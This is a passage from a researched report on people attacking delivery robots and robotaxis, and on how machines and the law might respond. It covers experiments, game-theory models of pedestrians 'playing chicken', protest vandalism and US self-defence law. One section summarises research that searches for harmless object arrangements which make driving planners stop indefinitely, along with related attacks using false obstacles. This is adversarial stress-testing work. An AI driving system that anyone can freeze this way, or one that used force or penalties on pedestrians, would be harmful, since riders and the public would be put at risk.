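A robot could try to discourage the attacker directly by acting angry. Nishiwaki and colleagues tested this with 23 children aged seven to nine, who each met a patrolling robot four times. The robot wore a different hat each time. In one meeting it just asked the child to move, and in each of the other three it showed a different kind of anger. In the "furious" version, it swung its arms and spoke loudly and quickly, with lines such as "Get out of the way, now!" In the "quiet" version, it looked away and spoke in a louder but deeper voice, and in the "scolding" version, it lectured the child like an annoyed teacher.

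The researchers made the anger build up gradually. A number *a* between 0 and 100 rose by 2 for every second that a child blocked the robot, and fell by 0.5 for every second that nobody did:

blocked for *t* seconds: *a* becomes min(100, *a* + 2*t*)

left alone for *t* seconds: *a* becomes max(0, *a* − 0.5*t*)

The robot acted mildly angry once *a* reached 65 and very angry once *a* reached 95. A child who stood in front of it from the start would see it act mildly angry after about 33 seconds and very angry after about 48. If everyone then left the robot alone, it would take up to 70 seconds to act normally again.

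Children blocked the furious robot an average of 2.9 times, compared with 4.7 times for the calm one. The other kinds of anger made no clear difference. Even furious anger didn't clearly reduce the total time children spent in the way, which matters more for deliveries. A colleague of the researchers had shown the children how to block the robot and invited them to try, so they weren't quite like children who start by themselves.

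Several people found the furious robot frightening, but one said it was the robot that had "thrilled" them most. The usual objection to machines that react is that the reaction can encourage attackers. Tan and colleagues cite earlier observations of people who began by covering a robot's sensors or hitting its bumpers to see what it would do, and then became more violent. A bored teenager could find an alarm or an angry voice rewarding, and would get much less entertainment from a robot that stops and goes quiet. A company would also have to explain why its robot was shouting at children.

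A gentler option is to give robots friendly faces, as Avride does by putting cartoon eyes on its delivery robots. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, thinks people attack Waymos partly because the cars don't look human. Tech Policy Lab's *Waymos' lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025) quotes him as saying that they were "more thrilling to vandalize than a mailbox" and that he couldn't see the same thing happening to "something that felt more like a person".

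The evidence is mostly against him. Billy Penn (2026) reported that Lindsay Ouellette, who wrote a dissertation on robot abuse at Temple University, found that making robots more humanlike didn't protect them by itself. Of the children interviewed about abusing the robot in the Osaka shopping centre, 74% described it as humanlike and 13% as machinelike. Half thought their actions were stressful or painful for it.

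A robot's behavior may matter more than its appearance. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) cites experiments in which people were less willing to switch off a robot that seemed agreeable and intelligent. A delivery robot that moves aside for a wheelchair might therefore earn more goodwill than one with expressive eyes, and it would be worth building even if it prevented no attacks.

### Designing cars for people who harass them

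Researchers have done much less to test how cars should discourage attacks. For *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), Moore, Currano and colleagues collected examples by disguising an ordinary car as a driverless one, with fake sensors, a "Driverless Vehicle" sign and a driver hidden in a car-seat costume. Interviews confirmed that most pedestrians believed the car was driverless.

Over four years and five studies in three countries, the researchers saw ten cases of what they call griefing, a term from online gaming for harassing other players by using a game's rules in unintended ways. The word suits robotaxis because someone who stands in front of one is using its rule about pedestrians in a way nobody intended. The cases ranged from playful to aggressive. The researchers counted the playful ones because any delay could be a problem for the car's developers and customers.

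Moore and colleagues' main lessons for designers were that cars need some way to deal with people who behave unexpectedly or aggressively, including people who are only playing, and that developers shouldn't wait for the novelty to wear off, because nobody knew how long that would take. In a longer paper with the same main title, they propose design principles, which they call speculative and offer to start a discussion. Six years later, people in San Francisco are still attacking the cars, even though the novelty has faded there.

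### When the attack is a protest

Cameras do little to deter people who want an audience. The campaigners who put cones on San Francisco's robotaxis posted their own video. So did the men in Sacramento who slammed a delivery robot onto the pavement and said they were protecting the world from AI.

*Robot Vandalism* (2026), a paper presented at a robotics conference in Edinburgh, argues that researchers are too quick to call attacks on robots senseless. If an attack is senseless, the natural remedies are to improve the robot or educate the public. The paper uses sociological theories of vandalism to re-examine the attacks on the Waymos in Los Angeles, a Knightscope security robot in San Francisco and hitchBOT in Philadelphia. It concludes that people sometimes destroy robots to express a political view or to gain something in a wider struggle over public space and power.

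The argument is most convincing for Los Angeles, where the attackers were already at a political protest. Protesters can treat a car as a symbol simply because it belongs to a large company and is nearby. Waymo's statement that it had no reason to think anyone had singled out its cars doesn't rule this out. The argument is hardest of the three to apply to hitchBOT, which only needed people to give it rides.

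*Rage against robots* (2023) also takes attackers' motives seriously, and compares the attackers with the machine wreckers of earlier centuries. After a woman in Brisbane kicked a robot dog in the head, Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* suggested that occasional hostility towards robots in shared spaces might be a sign of a healthy democracy, because governments and companies increasingly use such technology to watch people. That is a fair defence of suspicion, and perhaps of one kick, but it doesn't excuse breaking a windscreen with a passenger behind it.

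Other researchers would rather teach people how to behave around robots. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) recommends that schools, workplaces and public venues set rules for treating humanoid robots, and that public education explain the consequences of vandalism. This may help with children and with people who don't realise that kicking a robot can be a crime. It is unlikely to change the mind of Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor who blocked delivery robots in Philadelphia, because she presumably already understood what she was doing.

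People attack these machines for different reasons, so no single kind of prevention will stop all the attacks. The motives in this table are guesses based on what people said and did.

| Likely motive | Example | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or boredom | Children in the Osaka shopping centre | An adult nearby, or a robot that reacts less |
| Showing off | Men doing backflips off Waymos in San Francisco | No audience, and perhaps the risk of arrest |
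| Theft | Two men loading a Serve robot into a truck | Locks, tracking and video |
| Protest | Traffic cones on robotaxis in 2023 | A real say in where the cars operate |
| Uncontrolled anger | The man who attacked Doug Fulop's car | Probably none of these |

The last row is the most troubling, because the man in it threatened to kill the passengers. Deterrence and consent may work best on the attackers who do the least harm. A company that invests in either still has to decide what its cars should do when someone breaks a window.

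### Staying away

A company can respect opposition, or just avoid trouble, by keeping its machines out of an area for a while. Waymo did this in downtown Los Angeles in June 2025, after people had begun burning its cars. Fortune reported that the protests had calmed by the Monday, though a large group was still marching, which makes it hard to say when the cars should have returned. But many marches have a published route and start time, so a company could often keep its cars off the surrounding streets beforehand and let them return once the crowd has gone.

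Short closures take little service away from residents. If a company avoided a district on ten protest days a year, people there would lose less than 3% of the year's service. If it closed the district every night from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., they would lose a third of the hours, including many of those when buses are scarce and walking home feels least safe. Amina Green still thought Waymo was safer than ordinary ride-hailing after two men had trapped her in one of its cars. A permanent night-time closure would stop women like her from choosing Waymo at night because of what a few men did.

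Permanent exclusion is harder still to justify if a company bases it on damage alone. The districts with the most vandalism may be poor ones that already have bad transport, and their residents would lose a service because of attackers who may not live there. Staying away might not stop a determined attacker either. The Denver egg-thrower drives around the city looking for Waymos, so he could follow them to another district.

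Supporters of consent would prefer residents to decide whether to allow the machines, but residents' power to do so depends on the type of machine. In California, state regulators permit robotaxis, so after the gridlock of 4 July 2026 San Francisco's mayor had to write to the state's transport secretary to ask for rules. He wanted Waymo to share more information about its operations with local agencies, but seems not to have asked for a ban at major events, Barmann reports. Cities have more control over pavement robots, which Chicago allows under a pilot programme and some other places ban or restrict. Towns have very little control over drones.

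So residents often have more say over a pavement robot than over a two-tonne car. This seems backwards if consent is meant to let people refuse a serious risk. A state could keep its power to license robotaxis but let cities close particular streets for marches, festivals and emergencies. Such closures would have been useful in San Francisco on 4 July, whether or not anybody wanted to attack a car.

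Local approval wouldn't prevent every attack. A council can vote for delivery robots by a large majority and still leave hundreds of people furious, any one of whom could push a robot into a canal. But the approval process would give opponents a way to keep robots out without breaking any, and it would weaken their claim that nobody had asked them.

The most serious objection is that staying away rewards violence. If a company leaves a district after 20 attacks, it shows anyone who wants it to leave that attacks work. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of public opinion. San Francisco prosecutors charged just two men over 21 incidents, 17 in one case and four in the other. A company that treated each incident as a sign of local opposition would have given those two men more influence than thousands of residents who took the cars to work or wrote letters against them.

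Companies can avoid this by responding to danger and disagreement separately. If a crowd is burning cars, they should keep riders away until it stops, whatever the crowd wants. They should base the decision whether to return permanently on other grounds, such as a public vote, a hearing or complaints from people the machines have harmed. The OECD lists blocked pavements, property damage and injuries among Los Angeles residents' grievances about delivery robots. Operators should answer these complaints even if nobody attacks a robot, because responding only after attacks begin will teach people to attack.

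## Whether a machine that always yields invites attack

People may already be learning from everyday street crossings that they can make a robotaxi stop by stepping in front of it. Some researchers predicted this years before robotaxis became common, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models describe pedestrians who want to cross a road, so they need some changes to fit an attacker who wants to keep the car where it is.

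### Chicken at the crossing

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied the game to crossings in a paper printed in 2018, which he summarised in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). The table shows each side's loss in seconds, with the pedestrian's first. The numbers are invented, but they follow his description, in which pedestrians have far more to lose from a collision.

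| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0 and 5 | 1,000,000 and 10,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 5 and 5 | 5 and 0 |

If the car fails to stop with probability q, crossing costs the pedestrian 1,000,000 · q seconds on average and waiting costs 5. Crossing is therefore better when

q < 5/1,000,000, or 1 in 200,000

Human drivers sometimes fail to stop because they are drunk or looking at their phones. If one in 10,000 failed to stop, a pedestrian who crossed would lose an average of 100 seconds, so a sensible one would wait even with the right of way. An automated car with enough room to brake almost always stops, so people can cross in front of it "with impunity", as Millard-Ball puts it.

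This works only if pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, a condition that The Drive draws from his paper. If all the cars looked alike and more than one in 20 had a human driver, pedestrians would do better to wait, given the numbers above. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by their roof sensors.

Millard-Ball predicted that automated cars would be slow in dense city centres, and that some people would walk or cycle instead. Cities could respond with fences and fines for jaywalking, or give more streets to pedestrians. He told UC Santa Cruz that he had wanted to try stepping in front of an automated car but always saw them slightly too late.

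### Sequential chicken

Real pedestrians and drivers watch each other and adjust, rather than making one choice and waiting for the result. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a series of small games, which it calls sequential chicken.

A car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross, with the car y squares away and the pedestrian x squares away. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move either one square (slow) or two (fast). Neither can stop, steer or signal. For example, if both start four squares away and the pedestrian moves fast while the car moves slowly, the pedestrian ends the turn two squares away and the car three, so the pedestrian will get through first. Both lose time with every turn, and both lose much more in a collision.

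To find the best choice, the researchers work backwards from the possible endings. The value of any position, v(y, x), is the value of this game:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. When the two are equally far away, each should decide partly at random whether to slow down, and be more likely to do so as they get closer. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the contest is over and the faster one goes first. The chance that neither has slowed keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so two players who follow the best strategy will occasionally collide.

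A car that always slows down breaks this balance. The pedestrian does best by going fast every time, so the car loses every encounter. On a busy street, the car might never get anywhere, a failure roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

The threat needed to prevent this is small for any one pedestrian but adds up across a city. In the crossing example, the car would have to keep going a little more often than once in 200,000 times. Waymo was providing 400,000 trips a week in early 2026. If every trip included one contested crossing and the pedestrians never backed down, its cars would hit about two people a week. Camara and Fox call deliberately provoking crashes clearly undesirable and unethical in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022). Fox and colleagues had suggested earlier that better signals between car and pedestrian might reduce the risk,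 since in their model the two could communicate only through their movements.

### Tests with people

The researchers then tried to measure how much people care about avoiding a collision compared with saving time. They first had people play sequential chicken as a board game, and later used lidar to track pairs of people walking towards each other. In the walking experiments, only 11% of people's actions departed from the best strategy. But participants acted as if a collision were no worse than losing about three seconds, probably because they felt safe in the laboratory and treated the task as a competition. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, they cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

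*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real vehicle. Each of 27 participants crossed in front of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, participants had to take tiny steps, and a person on board could cut the power at any moment. Participants won 57% of the contested moments. They were more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts, but they again seemed to treat a collision as only about as bad as a three-second delay.

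The person on board used the switch to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing that person and wouldn't have been so aggressive without the safeguard. This is direct evidence that some people push harder when they trust a machine to stop. It is also evidence that most don't, at least when only asked to walk across a room.

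### Penalties smaller than a collision

A car could make blocking it unpleasant without hitting anyone. Camara and Fox discuss sounding the horn, spraying water at people who deliberately stand in the way, and driving uncomfortably close. In the model, a small penalty that happens often can deter people as well as a severe one that happens rarely.

Their proposal for driving close depends on two distances. Within the shorter one, the car can no longer stop in time:

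d(crash) = v · t + v²/(2μg)

Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time, μ the grip of its tyres and g the acceleration due to gravity. Beyond the longer distance, the pedestrian can get across before the car arrives, whatever it does:

d(escape) = v · T + w · v/u

T is the pedestrian's reaction time, u their walking speed and w the car's width. Between these distances, the pedestrian has to trust the car to brake. For a car 2 metres wide moving at 2 metres a second, with reasonable values for the other variables, this zone runs from about 1.3 to 4.9 metres. A car that moved slightly into the zone could make a pedestrian uneasy and still be able to stop.

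That might hurry along someone dawdling in the road. It is much less likely to work on an attacker, because a man holding the bumper or climbing on the bonnet has already chosen to be closer than that. Spraying him with water would not make him less dangerous to the passengers either.

### When blocking pays

Millard-Ball's pedestrian wants to get past the car and loses time by standing in front of it, but an attacker wants the standoff. A simple rule covers both. A person blocks the car if

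B > c · P + h · I

B is the benefit of blocking the machine, c the chance of being caught, P the penalty, h the chance of being hit and I the injury. All five are the person's own estimates, and B, P and I must be in the same units.

If a car never moves towards anyone, h is zero. With a benefit of 20 and a penalty of 500, the break-even chance of being caught is 4%. A 2% chance gives an expected penalty of 10, which isn't enough to deter anyone, but a 5% chance gives 25, which is.

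A car can therefore wait for everyone and still be a bad target, provided that attackers expect to be caught often enough. The chance of being caught is itself a product of several chances: that somebody reports the attack, that the police identify the attacker, and that a court punishes him. In Denver, Waymo had reported only seven of at least 30 eggings. If police could identify one attacker in five and courts punished half of those, the overall chance would be

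7/30 × 1/5 × 1/2 ≈ 2.3%

Reporting every attack would raise it to 10%, well past the break-even point, without any change to the cars. But reporting more attacks won't help if prosecutors, like those in Denver, don't think a crime has taken place.

Someone who attacks 30 times, with a 2% risk of being caught each time, has about a 45% chance of being caught at least once. But he still gains 20 from each attack against an expected loss of 10, so he has no reason to stop until he is caught. This may be why cameras have helped catch repeat offenders without clearly deterring them.

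A company could also deter people by raising h, but this is the worst option. The car can't reliably tell attackers from other people in its way, so it would have to threaten all of them. Reducing what people gain from an attack is safer. A car that reacts less may be less rewarding for bored teenagers to attack, but this won't deter someone who only wants the car to stay put.

### Stopping for nothing

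An attacker may not need to stand in the road. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) built a program that searches for situations in which driving software gives up without good reason. They allowed only harmless everyday objects and road users that a sensible driver would pass. They tested three planners, the parts of the software that decide when to go, stop or change lanes, from two open-source systems.

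All three had weaknesses, nine in total. Eight could keep a car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation, the car was still waiting after about 30 minutes even though the road ahead was clear, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never leave.

Only one of the nine looked like an ordinary programming mistake. The others came from excessive caution, such as keeping very wide safety margins or assuming too readily that something parked was about to move. This makes them hard to fix, because a margin small enough to get the car moving again may also bring it too close to a real cyclist. Wan and colleagues suggest trying to detect suspicious arrangements of objects and making the margins depend on speed, since a slow car needs less room.

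Other researchers have since found related problems. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) describes how ordinary roadside objects can lead driving software to break traffic laws, even when the objects are placed according to road design rules. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), false obstacles made an open-source system stop in a live traffic lane. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports that changing another vehicle's appearance could make a car brake hard or abandon an overtake.

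None of this shows that a Waymo has the same weaknesses, since commercial planners are secret and probably much better tested. But traffic cones still stop Waymo's cars, and remote staff don't always help. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck among cones that weren't blocking its way. It called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and the trip ran more than ten minutes late.

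Better software could recognise some bluffs. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a set of written driving problems for language models, includes one in which a pedestrian either crosses or lurches towards the road and stops short. A car that could tell the difference would lose less time to people who only pretend to step out. This would not have helped against the men who stopped Sherman Watson's Waymo, because they weren't pretending.

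### What people do around real cars

Caution alone doesn't seem to invite abuse. Some people in San Francisco step in front of robotaxis for fun, but the evidence suggests that most don't. The researchers who disguised an ordinary car as a driverless one saw harassment only ten times in four years. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides that June and found that pedestrians and drivers kept their distance from the car, apparently because they weren't sure what it would do.

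That uncertainty protects the cars only until people get used to them. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video study which found that pedestrians may take advantage of automated vehicles once they understand that the vehicles yield. According to Wan and colleagues, Waymo's early cars had trouble leaving stop signs because passing human drivers took advantage of their cautious driving, and Volvo and Uber also reported bullying.

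Waymo has since made its cars less timid. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, noticed a Waymo start to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw another creep forward before someone had finished crossing.

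This change would be a good test of the theory, but there seem to be no public figures on whether people blocked the cars less often afterwards. The attacks on Doug Fulop's and Watson's cars came after the change, as did the Denver eggings, but Waymo was also running many more trips by then. The company could compare how often people blocked its cars before and after each software update, ideally in cities that received the update at different times.

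Even a clear fall in blocking might be weak evidence about attacks. A more assertive car moves off sooner after a pedestrian has passed, but it still waits for someone who stays in front of it. Ordinary pedestrians would think they were more likely to be hit, while a determined attacker could still reasonably put the chance near zero.

The risk of being hit by a robotaxi isn't zero for anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls between Waymos and pedestrians and cyclists. But accidental danger is a poor deterrent, because it falls on careful pedestrians as well as attackers, and people who trust the car to stop won't take it into account.

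### People who don't calculate

The deterrence rule works best for someone who is sober, alone and fairly calm. The man who threatened to kill Fulop probably wasn't comparing a benefit of 20 with an expected penalty of 10. Doubling the penalty may not deter someone that angry. A drunk attacker may miscalculate by forgetting about the cameras or assuming a car will stop when it has no room to brake.

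An audience raises the benefit of an attack and lowers the apparent chance of being caught. Gizmodo quotes a witness to a robotaxi arson who saw some people encourage the attackers while others, shocked, started filming. "No one stood up," he said. About a dozen people took part in the Chinatown attack and police identified at least one, so each may have run a risk of about 8%. In the example above, that risk would have deterred them. Either the crowd made the attack worth much more than 20, or nobody in it was thinking about arrest.

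Attackers in a crowd may also be right to expect no punishment. ABC7's *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* reported that San Francisco police had not confirmed any arrests or citations after the backflips in the Marina District. Selika Josiah Talbott, the adviser on automated vehicles, urged police to be very strict at first, to send a message. That makes sense for people who are showing off, since many would probably stop if a few were fined.

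Political protesters may respond in the opposite way, because an arrest can bring their cause publicity. If the publicity is worth more to them than the fine costs, P is negative, and a higher chance of arrest makes blocking more attractive. The campaigners who put cones on San Francisco's robotaxis in 2023 also had grievances that no penalty would remove. Fortune (2023) reported that Waymo and Cruise cars had caused 12 recorded incidents involving the city's transport agency in about six months, including blocking a bus and stopping just in front of a light-rail train. Making the cars better at avoiding buses would probably have weakened the protest more than arresting the campaigners.

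## What the law lets a machine do to a person

In a game-theory model, spraying water at people who block a car or driving uncomfortably close to them might discourage them, but a company that did either on a real street might have to justify it in court. Judges have decided very few cases about robots, so lawyers mostly argue from older rules about fists, guns and traps. Most of the rules below are American, and many differ from state to state.

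### Self-defence against a robot

An American who hurts somebody in self-defence generally has to pass two tests, which *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains for engineers. The person must have reasonably believed, even if wrongly, that physical harm was imminent, and must have used force in proportion to the threat. Striking before the danger is imminent, or after it has passed, fails the first test, and answering a punch with a gun usually fails the second. Most states don't require people to retreat first, though some do in public places.

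A robot can't claim self-defence, because American law treats it as property with no right to preserve itself. For the same reason, a person who attacks a robot can pass the second test, proportionality, much more easily. Breaking a robot to avoid a bruise might be proportionate, although killing a person to avoid one would not be.

Zhu and colleagues imagine a tired person walking home alone at night. A robot follows quietly at a distance its designers consider safe, then speeds up to overtake. The person, already afraid of being stalked, lashes out. The researchers think this person could justify destroying the robot, even though it was harmless. In another example, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down, which is its safe state. This is so unexpected that the person feels threatened.

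These examples are hypothetical, and a jury might not think it reasonable to fear a robot the size of a picnic cooler. Zhu and colleagues argue that courts may have to be lenient because most people don't understand robots yet, but that argument will weaken as robots become familiar. It also doesn't apply to most vandals, such as the men in Sacramento who slammed a delivery robot onto the pavement, because they aren't afraid of the robots they attack.

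The researchers recommend that companies publicly promise to put people's physical wellbeing first in any conflict with a robot, even if that means losing the robot. A delivery company could easily promise this. A robotaxi company would have to word it more carefully, because the promise would also cover its riders.

*Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015) asks how hard you may shove an office robot that rolls over your foot. Froomkin and Colangelo summarise their answer in *Self-defense against overflying drones*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. People who fear for their own safety, or somebody else's, have the most freedom to act against a robot. People who are only protecting property generally can't do more damage than the property is worth, so they couldn't smash a $10,000 robot to save a $50 flowerpot. If courts consider how valuable a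 robot looks, designers have a reason to make robots look expensive.

The same rules could work against a robotaxi that creeps towards someone. A pedestrian who reasonably thought the car was about to crush him could probably break its sensors to stop it. Someone who started the confrontation has a weaker claim to self-defence, but he may regain the right by backing off. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, an 1896 Supreme Court case in which a man who had kicked another regained his right to self-defence by stepping back. A car that kept advancing on an attacker who had stepped back would be hard to defend in court.

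### Traps that protect property

A delivery robot has no right to defend itself, but its owner may use reasonable force to protect it. The best-known case on the limits of that force is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney, tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko came to steal old bottles and jars, and when he opened the door, the gun shot away part of his leg. He pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine. A jury ordered the Brineys to pay him $30,000, and the court upheld the award.

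The majority held that owners may not protect property with force likely to kill or seriously injure, unless the intruder also endangers people. It relied partly on the Restatement of Torts, which a post on The Volokh Conspiracy describes as a summary of common-law rules, not a statute. Under section 85, an owner can't do "indirectly and by a mechanical device" what he couldn't lawfully do in person, even if he puts up a warning sign.

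One justice dissented because he thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys only wanted to scare intruders, as they had said. A company whose robot hurt somebody with a device meant to frighten people would probably also say it only wanted to scare them. That defense would be weak if the company knew from its own tests that the device could cause serious injuries.

The court also listed cases from other states. In Colorado, a thief won damages after a filling-station operator hid a spring gun in an automatic petrol pump. In Virginia, a trap in a shoe repair shop killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door. A spring gun can't distinguish a policeman from a burglar, and software designed to recognise attackers would sometimes mistake an innocent person for one.

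*Katko* is clearly relevant to security robots, as Meyerowitz (2019) notes in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*. But the case involved a shotgun, and most companies would consider using something milder. The table gives the likely position under general American common law, though state statutes could change any of it.

| Response | To protect only the machine | To protect a rider in serious danger |
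|---|---|---|
| Alarm or spoken warning | Almost certainly lawful | Almost certainly lawful |
| Water spray | Perhaps lawful against a vandal who ignores a warning | Probably lawful |
| Electric shock | Doubtful, because the person may fall or have a weak heart | Perhaps lawful |
| Pushing someone at walking pace | Doubtful, especially if they are only in the way | Perhaps lawful, if the push is unlikely to knock them down |
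| Driving a car into someone | Unlawful | Perhaps lawful to prevent death or serious injury, if nothing milder would work |

The first column covers every delivery robot, since none carries a rider. Its owner could probably get away with having it spray attackers with water, but would risk a lawsuit from each child or wheelchair user it sprayed by mistake. Pepper spray would be worse, because California allows people to use it only for self-defence, which doesn't cover a robot protecting itself.

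Froomkin and Colangelo would go further and ban armed robots throughout the United States. They argue that people who knew no robot was armed would have much less reason to fear robots and would find it harder to justify attacking one. If so, a company that armed its robots would make it easier to excuse vandalism of other companies' robots as well as its own.

### Using a car to defend its rider

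The Autopian asks whether the legal standards for human self-defence can apply to a machine. For a robotaxi, the relevant rule is usually the one on defending others. California's penal code lets anyone defend a person who is about to become the victim of a crime, using enough resistance to prevent it. A taxi driver in San Francisco could have driven away from the man who threatened to kill Doug Fulop. The driver might also have had a legal defence for hitting the man, if the driver had good reason to think the man was about to kill someone and had no milder way to stop him.

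A remote worker who saw the attack on camera and told the car to leave could make much the same argument. A jury would ask what the worker saw and whether moving the car was necessary. Running the attacker over would be very hard to justify while the windows were intact and police were on their way, but easier once he had broken a window and was reaching inside.

Software that moves the car by itself has no beliefs for a jury to assess, and its programmers made their decision months earlier, when nobody was in imminent danger. A court might deal with this by analogy to *Katko*, where the majority quoted a textbook rule that an owner may use a dangerous device only against someone the owner could lawfully have injured in the same way if present. The court could ask what a driver in the seat could lawfully have done.

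That would leave a company less room for error than a human has. A company whose software mistakes a drunk for a killer may not have the defence that a driver may have for reasonably making the same mistake, because the textbook rule depends on who the person actually was. Zhu and colleagues also expect the law to give robots a "much more narrow" justification for protecting people than it gives people for protecting themselves.

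If the car hurts the wrong person, the victim would normally sue the company, either for its remote worker's carelessness or for a defective design. A rider who honestly asked for help probably wouldn't have to pay damages, but one who lied about an attack might. Criminal charges would be harder to bring, since prosecutors would usually have to show that a particular person, or the company itself, acted recklessly or meant to cause harm.

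California requires robotaxi companies to prove that they can pay for injuries their cars cause in collisions. But the state's insurance code doesn't let insurers cover losses from an insured party's wilful acts. A company that deliberately programmed its cars to push people might therefore have to pay the damages itself.

Companies can also face claims for doing too little to protect riders. California requires businesses that carry passengers for payment to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety. In *Lopez v. Southern California Rapid Transit District* (1985), the state's supreme court held that this includes protecting bus passengers from assaults by other passengers. A court might well extend the duty to robotaxis and to attackers outside the car. The duty wouldn't require the car to run anyone over, but if an attacker injured a rider while the road behind the car was empty,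 a jury would want to know why the car hadn't backed up.

### Laws for drivers fleeing a riot

In 2021, Oklahoma, Iowa and Florida passed laws that protect some people who injure protesters or rioters. The legislatures had human drivers in mind, and only Florida's wording fits a driverless car at all well.

| State | Whom the law protects | Could it protect a robotaxi company? |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | A vehicle's operator who unintentionally injures someone while fleeing a riot, with due care and a reasonable fear of death or serious injury | Doubtful, because the operator must be the one in danger |
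| Iowa | A driver who uses due care and injures someone blocking traffic during a protest or riot, but only from civil claims | Only if a court treated the company or its software as the driver |
| Florida | Anyone sued by a person who suffered the injury while furthering a riot | Possibly |

Oklahoma's law shows the difficulty best. A robotaxi's rider may be terrified but isn't operating the car, and the software operating it can't die. A separate Florida law treats an automated driving system as a vehicle's operator, but it covers traffic rules. Florida's riot defence doesn't depend on that law, because a company can be the defendant in a lawsuit whether or not it was driving.

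None of these laws would have helped the riders described earlier, because they were in California, which has no equivalent. Oklahoma and Florida also define a riot as involving at least three people, so neither Fulop's lone attacker nor the two people who attacked Sherman Watson's car would count. Oklahoma's law covers only unintentional injuries, so it wouldn't cover those caused by a car programmed to push through a crowd.

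Extending this kind of immunity to robotaxis would be a bad idea. A frightened driver who misjudges a crowd makes that mistake in one car, but a fleet could repeat it in thousands. The company also has years to plan for a riot, so it has much less need than the driver for a law that forgives split-second errors.

### What regulators require of a stopped car

California has the most detailed American rules on stopped robotaxis. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on 28 April. The rules on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

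California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* follows SAE's definitions, including the one for a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to describe how a car would stop safely after a dangerous failure, away from moving traffic where practicable. Companies must also certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks, but there seems to be no matching requirement for physical attacks.

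Some of the general wording in California's rules still helps a rider under attack. A company must provide a voice link for "failures or other conditions" that endanger passengers, which surely include a man smashing the windows. The company must also certify that its cars obey traffic law except "when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. So the rules appear to let a robotaxi cross on red to escape an attacker, and doing so might have saved Watson from his attacker. The rules don't excuse hitting anyone, because the exception covers traffic law, not the law on assault or negligence.

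Since July, the law has also required companies to have staff who can keep a car still, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A police officer who reached an attacked car could therefore get it moving, but the rider has no right to do the same.

Officials can now also send companies an emergency message naming an area to avoid. The rules define an emergency as a sudden event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services, which would easily include a riot. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department adopted this wording after commenters objected that its draft went beyond the statute. The DMV's announcement describes a stricter rule, under which cars already inside the area must leave. The regulation's wording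 is more realistic, because a car can't leave while people are sitting on it.

The reporting rules could improve the poor public record of attacks. Companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations", a term narrower than "immobilisation" in this report. It covers only cars running without a driver, and depends partly on manual intervention, which includes someone getting in and driving the car. An attacked car that staff had to retrieve might therefore appear in the state's records, but Fulop's car probably wouldn't, because it drove off on its own.

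The department can revoke a company's permit if its cars pose an "unreasonable risk" of injury. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, notes that the rules never define this term. The department would have an easy case against a company whose software sometimes made its cars push pedestrians aside.

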